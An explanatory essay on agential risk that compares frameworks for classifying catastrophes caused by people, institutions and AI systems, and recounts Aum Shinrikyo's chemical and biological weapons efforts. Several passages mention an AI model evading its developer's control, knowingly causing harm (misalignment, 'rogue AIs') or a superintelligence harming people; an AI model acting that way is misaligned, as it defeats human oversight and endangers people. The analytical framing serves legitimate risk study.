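# Agential risks: how to analyse and manage catastrophes caused by intelligent agents

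## What an agential risk is

An agential risk is a risk of catastrophe that comes mainly from the choices of one or more agents, which can be people, groups, states, companies or AI systems. A cult that hopes to start a world war poses such a risk. So does a laboratory whose staff might accidentally release a dangerous virus, because they chose to work with it and chose how carefully to handle it. An asteroid impact is not an agential risk because it doesn't result from an agent's choices. In 2016, the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the term to existential risk studies, an academic field that examines how humanity might die out or suffer permanent ruin. Torres complained that the field had described dangerous technologies at length but had said very little about who might use them.

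### How large a catastrophe

Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely in scale. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews risk methods for firms that aim to build AI as good as people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. It loosely defines a catastrophic risk as one of, for example, several million deaths or severe disruption to the global political order. California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI models, sets a far lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

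AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, lists three kinds of AI model conduct that can count as a catastrophic risk: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and evading the control of the model's developer or user. The act therefore covers both an AI system that helps a human attacker and one that acts alone. Several million deaths is tens of thousands of times more than 50, so a claim of "catastrophic risk" is of little use to a reader unless its author states the threshold.

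An existential risk is worse than either, and its harm is permanent. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) adopted the definition given by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2002: an event that annihilates humanity or severely and permanently reduces its quality of life. Torres used "extinction risk" for annihilation and "stagnation risk" for the lasting reduction, such as a return to Palaeolithic living conditions.

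The threshold also determines which agents belong in the analysis. If it is set at 50 deaths, the possible culprits include ordinary terrorist groups and criminal gangs, but if it is set at extinction, very few agents would aim for that result. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, gave the example of North Korea, which might start a nuclear war out of nationalism and so cause a global catastrophe, but which wants to survive and has no reason to want humanity extinct.

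### Agents and tools

Torres defined an agent as any entity, whatever it is made of, that can choose its own actions, and a tool as any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. On this account, a tool does harm only when an agent uses it, deliberately or by mistake. For example, someone has to engineer a pandemic pathogen or launch a missile. Torres called this pairing of agent and tool an "agent-tool coupling".

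Torres supported the claim with a thought experiment about two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, who are compassionate and almost never violent. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Torres argued that an observer who considers both the technologies and the inhabitants would judge X extremely safe and Y more likely to destroy itself, whereas one who counts only the technologies would judge X more dangerous.

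This shows that a count of weapons cannot rank two worlds by danger, but not that the inhabitants' wishes always matter more than the number of weapons. Suppose, with invented figures, that X has 100 weapons, each with a one in a million chance of being used deliberately in a given year, while Y has a single weapon with a one in a hundred chance. The yearly probability of deliberate destruction is then about 0.01 per cent in X and 1 per cent in Y, as Torres would expect. If each weapon in either world also has a one in 5,000 chance of going off by accident each year, the total risk rises to about 2 per cent a year in X and 1.02 per cent in Y, so the peaceful world is more dangerous. Torres allowed for this, and suggested that error is the most likely cause of catastrophe in X and deliberate attack the greatest threat in Y.

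These definitions are imprecise in places. Torres granted that there might be "one or two exceptions" to the rule that tools need agents, but didn't name any. Present AI systems pose a greater difficulty. Torres treated narrow AI as a tool and held that a system becomes an agent once it reaches human-level intelligence, yet the definition of an agent mentions only the capacity to choose. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, calls deep-learning systems "neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents" and describes them instead by their combinations of agency-relevant properties. The ambiguity need not prevent analysis, since the same system may be an attacker's tool in one scenario and the attacker in another. Whether an AI system needs agency to cause a catastrophe at all is a separate question.

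### Terror and error

Torres divided agential risks into terror, where the agent intends to cause the catastrophe, and error, where the agent causes it by accident. The astronomer Martin Rees and others had already used this distinction, which does not depend on the size of the disaster. An example of error would be a state misreading its early-warning system and responding to a nuclear attack that never happened. Another is the contamination of a fairly benign flu sample with a dangerous strain of H5N1 bird flu at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control. Torres thought that far more agents might cause an existential disaster by accident than would ever try to, and that their number would grow as hobbyists gained access to technologies that only professionals now handle.

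Some cases are both terror and error. Torres imagined a state that wants to dominate the world through nuclear strikes but misjudges how many missiles would cause a nuclear winter that ends humanity. The state intended mass death but not extinction, so its war is terror when classified as a catastrophe and error when classified as an extinction. Analysts therefore need to say which harm the label refers to.

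### Misuse, accident and structure

Researchers on AI classify the causes differently. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) started from the prevailing split between misuse, where people use AI unethically and in the clearest cases maliciously, and accident, where an AI system behaves in unintended ways. They argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to a single agent who could have behaved better, whether a malicious user who might have had different motives or less access, or an engineer who might have been more patient and cautious. They added a structural perspective for situations where a technology has changed everyone's incentives, so that the danger would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. Their example is Europe's railways before 1914. Interlocking timetables required fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise,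 and on a prominent but disputed reading this contributed to the outbreak and scope of the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. In Torres's terms, this case would be an error shared by several governments.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, use four areas:

- **Misuse:** the user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
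- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises among many people, organisations or systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

They group risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI system. They also warn that the groups overlap and don't cover every risk. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had proposed four categories and labelled the cause of each: malicious use (intentional), AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal).

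These authors disagree most over how to classify an AI system that acts against people. It fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of an accident, because nobody intended the system's behaviour, and Koessler and Schuett also discuss misalignment under accidents. Shah and colleagues treat the AI system as an adversary and give it a separate area. Torres listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the agents that might cause a catastrophe on purpose, which places it under terror. Anyone comparing two published estimates of "accident risk" therefore needs to check whether each includes hostile AI systems.

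A car crash in early 2018, though far smaller than the catastrophes this field studies, illustrates the other differences. One of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared oversensitive brakes would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

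| Scheme | What separates the classes | Where the crash falls |
|---|---|---|
| Torres | Whether an agent intended the harm | Error: the engineers chose to disable the brake and wanted nobody hurt |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have lowered the risk | Accident at first sight; structural once the pressure on the engineers comes into view |
| Shah and colleagues | Which actor, if any, has bad intent | Nearest to a mistake, but a poor fit |
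| Hendrycks and colleagues | Whether the cause is intentional, structural, accidental or internal | Organisational risk, with competitive pressure behind it |

The crash fits these categories poorly because of how they are worded. Nobody told the car to hurt anyone, so it was not misuse, and the car operated as its developers had set it, so it was not misalignment. A mistake requires a system unaware of the harm ahead, but this one had detected the victim. The risk was not structural either, because leaving a single safety control on would have prevented the death. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reach a different answer because they look more at the continuing risk than at the one crash. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have disabled the same brake. This broader test suits a regulator trying to reduce future deaths, while an investigator who has to explain a particular death will want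 the narrower one.

The engineers' conduct also shows how badly the accident–misuse split handles negligence. A commenter on the blog post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* read it as saying that much of the existential risk from AI may come from unintended but negligent events, which fall between the two classes. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" does ascribe blame when a company has released a product, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Because people understand these words so differently, it is safer to record intention and fault separately.

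### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a thing or condition that could do harm, such as a stored virus or a stock of warheads. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe risk modelling as relating hazards to the likelihood of adverse events and the magnitude of the harm. They favour mapping the causal pathways from hazard to harm, then estimating how likely each pathway is and how severe the resulting harm would be.

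Analysts can map a risk that involves an agent with a threat model, which describes a path from a particular agent, with its aims and means, to a particular harm. "Terrorists might misuse AI" is not a threat model because it doesn't specify an aim, means or harm, but "a small group that wants mass casualties, has some scientific training and relies on a chatbot for the expertise it lacks" is at least the beginning of one. For misuse, Shah and colleagues propose that analysts ask what the AI system can do, what kinds of people might exploit it and what they would do with it, then estimate the expected damage from each plausible path. Evaluators then know which capabilities to test for.

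Likelihood is the probability that events run the whole length of the path within a stated period, and severity is the amount of harm at the end of it. One international standard, which Koessler and Schuett cite, defines risk as the combination of the two. The simplest combination is the product:

expected harm = probability × severity

A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10 million deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year. A government might reasonably prepare for them quite differently, which is a good reason to report the probability and the death toll along with their product. "Existential" describes a risk's severity and "agential" describes its kind of cause, but neither term indicates how probable the risk is.

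Earthquakes also have a likelihood and a severity, and engineers can estimate both from past tremors. Stronger buildings reduce the damage from an earthquake but don't change its probability. The probability of an attack does depend on the defence, because an attacker can study the defence and switch to another target, method or date, or give up. Models of adaptation try to quantify this dependence. The record of past attacks reflects what people tried against the defences of the time, so it may mislead once those defences change. Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to work well on mistakes, where no adversary exists, but for misuse they give their own test attackers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may try much harder than a tester would. Jackson and colleagues point out that even the established frameworks for analysing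 attackers in cybersecurity assume human-driven threats with fairly stable characteristics and make no allowance for an AI system as the attacker.

### How the term developed

Torres traced existential risk studies to *The End of the World*, a 1996 book by the philosopher John Leslie, and dated its start as a formal discipline to the early 2000s. Bostrom's 2002 paper classified the risks in several ways but, Torres objected, mentioned malicious agents only in the vaguest terms. Torres published this objection in February 2016, along with a proposal for a new subfield. A journal article in August defined "agent" and "tool" and listed the types of agent that might want an existential catastrophe. In December, Torres (2016) put the question to readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in *Who would destroy the world?*

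Two further papers came out in 2018. *Who shapes global risk*, a survey of this literature on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats them as the major early works and summarises their central idea that a would-be destroyer's motive matters more than the method, because understanding the motive improves the chance of stopping the attack. The survey also records a shift away from that idea, towards society's vulnerabilities and towards powerful institutions that build dangerous technologies without wanting a disaster. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) partly follows this shift. It sorts agents by their aims, whereas the earlier papers sorted them by identity and motive, and it proposes a merger with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts from who would bear most responsibility for a global catastrophe.

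The definition of agential risk has narrowed. In the *Bulletin* essay, it covered agents who would cause a catastrophe "either intentionally or accidentally". The 2023 paper refers to agents *willing* to destroy the world who gain the technical ability to do so, which leaves out laboratory accidents and misjudged nuclear wars. The wider definition is more useful to a risk analyst. If Torres was right that far more agents could cause a catastrophe by accident than would choose to, the narrower one may omit most of the danger.

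On the wider definition, an analyst has eight questions to answer, in an order that lets each answer feed the ones after it:

1. Which agents could cause the harm, and what does each of them want?
2. Do past cases show agents of that kind with both the intent and the capability?
3. How likely is an attempt to succeed, given every step it requires?
4. How would the agent change its plans in response to defences?
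5. How much does AI add to what a human attacker could already do?
6. Could an AI system itself be the agent?
7. Which measures would reduce the risk, and at what cost?
8. What could show the analysis to be wrong, and how much of it is safe to publish?

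## Listing the agents and what they want

Almost any person or organisation could appear on a list of dangerous agents, so an analyst needs a rule for excluding most of them. Torres proposed one in the August 2016 article. Suppose everyone on Earth had access to a "doomsday button" that would cause an existential catastrophe. Who would press it on purpose? Pressing a button takes no money, skill or accomplices, so the answer depends only on what each agent wants. An analyst can therefore compare the motives of a penniless cult with those of a nuclear-armed state.

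### Who would press the button

Torres argued that anyone who pressed the button to cause extinction would have to meet two conditions. In Torres's terms, the agent must be suicidal, meaning it does not care about surviving the catastrophe, and omnicidal, meaning it wants every other human being to die. An agent is omnicidal in the full sense, wanting every human being to die, only if it meets both conditions.

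Most of the agents usually considered dangerous would not want to destroy humanity. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change the world and to survive the change. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity. Even a suicide bomber or a kamikaze pilot usually dies for a group that he expects to live on.

Torres set weaker requirements for an agent who wants a stagnation catastrophe, which people survive. Such an agent could be suicidal, omnicidal or neither, but not both. Torres also imagined a "catastrophe button", which would do enormous damage but isn't meant to end humanity, and thought the main danger from states and political terrorists was that they might press this button.

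Some of Torres's own examples don't fit the two conditions for extinction. A superintelligence that took human bodies apart for raw material would cause extinction, but it would expect to survive and might not care whether people lived or died. James Lee, who took hostages at a Discovery Channel building in 2010, demanded that people stop having children. Torres thought he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone, which would end the species within a lifetime or so without killing anybody. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also wants humanity to die out, but it rejects violence and coercion. The two conditions describe a person who wants to kill everybody, so an analyst who used them as a definition would miss other agents who might cause extinction.

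### Torres's lists of 2016 and 2018

Torres sorted the agents who might cause a catastrophe into five types, starting with superintelligence. It might be hostile because somebody built it that way, in which case its programmers would be agential risks too, but Torres thought it more likely that people would get in the way of its goals.

Idiosyncratic actors have private reasons, often a grievance. Torres's examples were the two teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had spent years in a zoning dispute with his town. In 2004 Heemeyer spent more than two hours driving an armoured bulldozer through buildings. He was the only person who died. Sympathetic residents said he had tried hard not to injure anyone, so Torres used him as a model for someone who might want to destroy civilisation but not its inhabitants. Torres thought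 this type probably had the most potential members.

Ecoterrorists blame humanity or its technology for ruining the natural world. Torres noted that the vast majority of environmental movements have been peaceful, and used exceptions such as Lee and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as examples. Kaczynski wanted to dismantle industrial civilisation and regarded any resulting deaths as incidental.

Torres worried about religious terrorists because some believers care only about the next life, whereas a political group needs a world to govern. Some apocalyptic movements have held that the world must be destroyed to be saved. Torres counted Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, among them, although scholars dispute how well the "apocalyptic" label explains such groups. Other movements have turned to mass suicide, as 39 members of Heaven's Gate did in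 1997. Torres conceded that no notable group had combined the two tendencies, so the case for treating religious terrorists as an extinction risk depends on a forecast that one will.

Torres also included under religion some people who are not terrorists, such as American "dominionists", who want government to follow biblical law. He did so because a global state run that way could mean permanent stagnation. Here the question is whose political programme would be disastrous if it won everywhere, rather than who would press a doomsday button. Rogue states, the fifth type, are included for a similar reason. They would not want extinction, but one that became a world government with absolute control could hold humanity down permanently.

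The sorting also depends heavily on which of an agent's beliefs the analyst takes seriously. In August 2016 Torres put the Islamic State among the movements that had advocated something like omnicide. That December, in the *Bulletin* essay, Torres cited the same group as one that would *not* want to destroy the world, because it wanted Muslims to control the Middle East. Both descriptions have some basis in what the group professed, so an analyst who starts by labelling it "apocalyptic" or "political" has already decided how to classify it before doing any analysis.

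The December essay added negative utilitarians, who believe that the ultimate aim of morality is to minimise suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity, since nobody would be left to suffer. By 2018 Torres listed six types of agent. Torres had placed negative utilitarians in a wider class of "misguided moral actors", added hostile extraterrestrials to the hypothetical cases alongside superintelligence, and stopped treating states as a separate type. Torres also published a survey of real people who had expressed a wish to kill humanity or bring down civilisation.

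Simon Knutsson objected on the forum LessWrong that a list of people who have *expressed* omnicidal urges leaves out those who have kept quiet about wanting to kill everyone, or about holding a morality that implies it would be right. He also pointed to a footnote in which Torres allowed that classical utilitarianism, taken to its extreme, could arguably create an existential risk too. The survey is evidence that omnicidal wishes exist, but it can't show how common they are, because it doesn't count the people who kept quiet or those who said such things without meaning them. And if the list includes followers of every doctrine that someone can use to argue for extinction, it will include many philosophers who have never considered harming anyone.

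The list keeps changing for two further reasons. The first is that people can disagree about what counts as the harm. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres argues that transhumanism and related Silicon Valley ideologies are as committed to eliminating *Homo sapiens* as negative utilitarians are, even though many of their followers claim to care deeply about avoiding extinction and would reject the label. In 2016, Torres had treated the loss of a posthuman future as part of what makes a catastrophe existential. In the later article, the arrival of that future could itself be the extinction. An analyst has to decide which of these outcomes is the harm before identifying who wants it.

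New grievances also appear. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI is producing social conditions, such as reordered labour markets, that have historically accompanied the start of political violence. Its account is theoretical, but if it is right, some of Kaczynski's successors will see AI as an enemy rather than a weapon.

### Aims and motives

Torres reorganised the subject in 2023 around four aims: killing a large part of the human population, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. An agent can have more than one aim, though Torres found that many name only one as their ultimate goal. An aim is what the agent is trying to bring about, and a motive is why. Torres described the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning that an analyst who knows one can infer little about the other.

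The table sorts some of Torres's cases this way. Its last column uses a strict version of the button test, in which the button leaves nobody alive or able to have children.

| Agent | Motive | Aim | Would the agent press an extinction button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler, Stalin and Mao | Ideology and power | Mass killing | No: none of them sought to end all human life |
| Ted Kaczynski | Hostility to industrial technology | Ending civilisation | Probably not, but Torres thinks he would have pressed one that ended civilisation |
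| Shoko Asahara, leader of Aum Shinrikyo | Religious prophecy | Triggering a world war | No: he expected the faithful to survive |
| The Columbine killers | Revenge | Mass killing | Torres thinks so |
| James Lee | Defence of the natural world | Extinction through an end to births | Probably, if it worked by sterilisation |
| A negative utilitarian willing to act | Ending suffering | Extinction | Yes, on a literal reading of the doctrine |

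Lee and Kaczynski both acted out of concern for wild nature, but Lee wanted to end human births, while Kaczynski wanted to end factories. A negative utilitarian shares Lee's aim but might not care about wilderness at all. An analyst who labelled both men "ecoterrorists" would record why they were angry but not how much harm they hoped to do.

An agent's aims and motives are useful for different parts of an analysis. The aim determines how severe the intended harm is and which means the agent would reject. Torres suggested that a negative utilitarian would avoid any weapon likely to leave many survivors in pain, while someone who only wanted to end civilisation would avoid one that might kill everybody. The motive helps to predict who might join, what might provoke them and what might dissuade them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly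 separates intent from entity, treating them as two of seven dimensions for describing an AI risk.

The aims are harder to assign than the table suggests. Very few people want a world war for its own sake. Asahara wanted what he thought would come after it, so war was a means as well as an aim. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* cites Asahara as an example of someone who sought to end all human life, but then adds that a few faithful would survive. Whether he expected survivors determines whether he counts as an omnicidal agent. It also affects his choice of weapon, because someone who expects to rule the survivors needs a weapon that leaves some people alive.

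### Does the button predict behaviour?

Nobody can run the button test. Torres wrote that the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button and that Lee probably would have, but all three died during or just after their attacks. These predictions are judgements about character, based only on what the three said and did.

Even a correct answer might not carry over to real attacks, because the test measures a wish at one moment, and a real attacker needs persistence at least as much. A serious attempt at mass murder can take years, during which people lose their nerve, quarrel, fall ill, start a relationship or confide in someone who calls the police. A person who would press the button in a moment of despair might never sustain a plot, while someone who would recoil from it may join a violent movement for modest reasons and go a little further each year.

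Real weapons also cause suffering, unlike the button. A negative utilitarian might press a button that painlessly ended all life but refuse to start a plague, which would cause immense suffering and might well leave survivors. That person passes Torres's test but would not be a threat with the weapons available now.

Asking whether an agent would press a button that caused human extinction is still a useful way to check a list, if the analyst varies the question. With the threshold at several million deaths, the extinction button alone would leave out most of the agents who matter. The analyst can also ask whether the agent would press a button that killed a million people, one that ended industrial society but left most people alive, or one that killed everyone except the agent's own followers. The answers place a group more precisely than a single yes or no, and they show the point at which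 it would stop.

Intent is not the only way onto the list, because people can press a button by accident. Torres gave an arithmetical illustration in the *Bulletin*. Out of a population of 10 billion, suppose that only 500 people have access to a doomsday button, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in a given decade. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that somebody presses it is

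1 − (1 − 0.01)^500 ≈ 0.993

or about 99 per cent per decade. The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the invented 1 per cent. If the chance for each person is 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 39 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it is about 5 per cent. Independence may not hold either, since 500 people who work under the same rules and use the same equipment will share many of their mistakes and precautions. Still, an analyst who lists only those who want a catastrophe would leave out all 500. The people most likely to have access to something so destructive are the staff of the organisations that build it.

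### Institutions that don't want a catastrophe

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on societal collapse, starts from those organisations. In remarks that appear in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he defines "agents of doom" as "the large, psychopathic corporations and groups which produce global catastrophic risk". His examples are the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. He denies that humanity as a whole, or human nature, is to blame. According to a summary of his BBC article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all stem from secretive and unchecked power. SERI uses "agents of doom" in nearly the opposite sense, for individuals and groups who set out to kill vast numbers of people.

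Kemp asks who would be most responsible for a catastrophe, rather than who would want one, as Torres does. Few organisations have the resources to build nuclear arsenals or the largest AI models. Those organisations gain the profit or military advantage, while everyone shares the danger, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to object in time. This can lead to disaster without anyone wanting it, including the organisations' directors.

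The argument is strong for nuclear weapons, because two states, the United States and Russia, own nearly 90 per cent of the warheads, and no cult or lone attacker has any. It is weaker where the means of harm are cheap or spreading, as Torres feared they would be in biology. It also tends to conflate an organisation's contribution to a hazard with the difference it would make by stopping. An oil company that closed its wells tomorrow would have contributed a great deal to climate change, but its competitors might replace much of the lost output. An organisation's responsibility depends on what it has done, but a risk estimate has to consider what would happen if it behaved differently.

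The word "agent" fits some organisations better than others. A company can arguably choose its own actions, as Torres's definition requires, because its board and executives can adopt a policy, carry it out and reverse it. Nobody makes such decisions for "the fossil fuel industry", which consists of competing firms, some of them state-owned, and the military-industrial complex is even less unified. An analyst who treats an industry as one agent may attribute intentions to it that no one in it holds. Calling a corporation "psychopathic", as Kemp does, has the same problem. Psychologists measure psychopathy in people, so Kemp is comparing the corporation's behaviour to that of psychopathic people.

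An analyst can ask who could have made a different decision, and when. If the answer is a particular board or ministry, it goes on the list of agents. If every firm would have faced the same pressure and made the same choice, the danger is a structural risk of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, and the analyst should examine the incentives.

Kemp's cases also expose a gap in Torres's division between terror and error. An oil company that knows the climate forecasts and keeps drilling doesn't intend a catastrophe, but "error" suggests an accident, like a technician mislabelling a flask. Lawyers call knowingly taking an unjustified risk "recklessness". Recording it separately would help an analyst choose a response, because better training may help people who make mistakes but will do little for an organisation that understands the danger and accepts it.

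### Malevolent people who gain power

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, look inside the institutions, at the people who lead them. They use four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating and deceiving others for one's own benefit, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
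- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- **Psychopathy:** callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- **Sadism:** taking pleasure in other people's pain.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, which has led some psychologists to propose a single underlying "dark factor". Everyone falls somewhere on each scale, but Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people who score extremely high on at least some of them. Their leading examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. As the table shows, none of the three would have pressed an extinction button. Althaus and Baumann worry instead that such a person might start a great war, ignore warning signs while running an advanced AI project, or use advanced technology to make a dictatorship permanent.

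Their historical evidence is correlational. The dictators who caused some of the worst atrocities appear to have had these traits. Their paper itself raises most of the objections to this evidence. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. Political instability may both cause atrocities and favour ruthless candidates, which could explain the correlation. Power may itself make people worse. The paper also concedes that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than anyone's personality.

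They reply that leaders with a similar ideology have behaved very differently, as Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism but caused far less harm. They also cite studies in which people with dark traits were more willing to support political violence, and one in which US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. They add that few people doubt psychopathy plays some part in ordinary murder, so it would be odd if it played none in murder on a larger scale.

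The comparison with Khrushchev is suggestive, but he led the Soviet Union in a different period, after Stalin's terror had discredited some of its own methods. The argument also risks circularity, because much of the evidence that Stalin was sadistic is what he did in power, and the same acts can't serve as independent evidence of what sadism causes. A fairer study would rate leaders on what people knew of them before they took office and then compare their records. Althaus and Baumann agree that a more rigorous analysis would be valuable, call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak", and say they are only somewhat confident in those links. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*.

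If the traits do matter, analysts would want to know who has them, but this is very hard to find out. Most tests are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent, dishonest person can lie on them. Former colleagues may give better information, unless the person being assessed has charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but researchers would have to develop them on people with a diagnosis, who have mostly been caught already and may differ from those who haven't.

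Psychologists have studied psychopathy largely in prisons, so they have mostly seen psychopaths who are impulsive and unsuccessful. A standard test, the revised Psychopathy Checklist, has 20 items in two groups. One group covers traits such as cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, reactive anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that someone who scores high on cruelty and manipulation but low on impulsiveness is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, despite having a lower total score. They reason that self-control keeps a person out of prison and helps in a career.

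Malevolent people are rare, which makes screening for them even harder. If 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office were malevolent, a test that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would flag about 50 other people, so roughly 85 per cent of those flagged would not be malevolent. (These figures are invented, and optimistic about the test's accuracy.) The malevolent candidate it missed might be the best liar of the 10. Any proposal to screen leaders would also have to prevent governments from abusing the test to brand their opponents psychopaths. An analyst can partly avoid the need for a diagnosis by asking how much damage a malevolent person could do in a given post, and who could stop them.

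### Combining the approaches

Torres merged the agential risk framework with Kemp's, reasoning that humanity will have to deal with both kinds of danger. The two fit together fairly well, though Torres and Kemp differ over blame. Torres had always insisted that catastrophe requires an agent and a tool. Kemp's institutions supply most of the tools, Torres's omnicidal agents might want to use them, and the leaders who trouble Althaus and Baumann already control them.

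A nuclear war can involve all three. Governments and their contractors built the arsenals and keep them ready to fire. In the United States the president alone can order a strike, so one person's temperament may matter a great deal in a crisis. A cult that wanted a world war might try to provoke such a crisis. An analyst working only from Torres's list would study the cult, while one following Kemp would study the arsenals and might never consider the president's character. An analyst combining the approaches would record who supplies the weapons, who can decide to use them and who might want them used, along with each agent's aim and whether it would act intentionally, recklessly or by mistake.

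That changes which agents deserve attention. A hostile group with no weapons becomes more important if it could set off somebody else's, and a harmless-looking company becomes more important if its products would be useful to such a group. It can also lead analysts to overestimate the total risk. If a cult provokes a war that a reckless president escalates and a weapons ministry made possible, an analyst who adds together each agent's probability of causing it will count the same war three times.

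## Checking intent and capability against past cases

In a threat model, the analyst claims that an agent wants to cause a particular harm and could do so. The analyst can test both claims against past cases by finding similar agents and asking what they were trying to do, what they managed to make or use, and what stopped them.

Claims about intent and claims about capability need different evidence. A manifesto is weak evidence of intent, because people threaten things they would never do. Years of work and large sums spent on a weapon are much better evidence. For capability, the analyst should count what a group produced and used, and treat its plans and purchases only as signs of what it hoped for. The analyst should also count failed attempts, because a history of only successful attacks leaves out groups that wanted to attack but lacked the skill.

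There are very few past cases involving unconventional weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. One was the anthrax letters posted to American politicians and news organisations in 2001. The other was the programme of Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders later described much of it to researchers. According to Reader (2012), in *Globally Aum*, security services still treat Aum as the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism. Misreading this one cult can therefore distort many risk assessments.

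### Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes

Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to Aum's. It began in the mid-1980s as a small Tokyo yoga school run by Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its worldwide membership at about 50,000, with three times as many members in Russia as in Japan, and its assets at more than $1 billion. Its inner circle included a physician, a chemist and a former doctoral student in virology.

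Much of what outsiders know about the weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study led by a former US Navy secretary. The team interviewed former leaders in prison, some of them on death row. In the expanded Japanese edition, *オウム真理教*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) report that prison visits lasted an hour at most, that the rules forbade recording, and that the head of the biological programme would not talk to them. They add that their informants had gaps in their memories and their own points of view.

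The cult turned violent in stages. In 1988 its leaders hid the accidental death of a follower, and the next year they murdered his friend, who wanted to leave. Later in 1989 they killed a lawyer who was representing members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990 the cult spent about $7 million running 25 candidates for parliament, but Asahara won only 1,783 votes. Soon afterwards he told his lieutenants to obtain a biological weapon.

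The cult worked on botulinum toxin and later on anthrax. In 1990 they sprayed huge volumes of what they believed was the toxin near the parliament building, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. One member slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism.

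The chemical programme worked better. Aum made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed people with it in Matsumoto in 1994. On 20 March 1995, members released it on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016). Danzig and colleagues give the same number of deaths but count 6,000 people treated in hospital. Two days after the attack, police raided the cult's buildings and made hundreds of arrests. Between 80 and 90 per cent of members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

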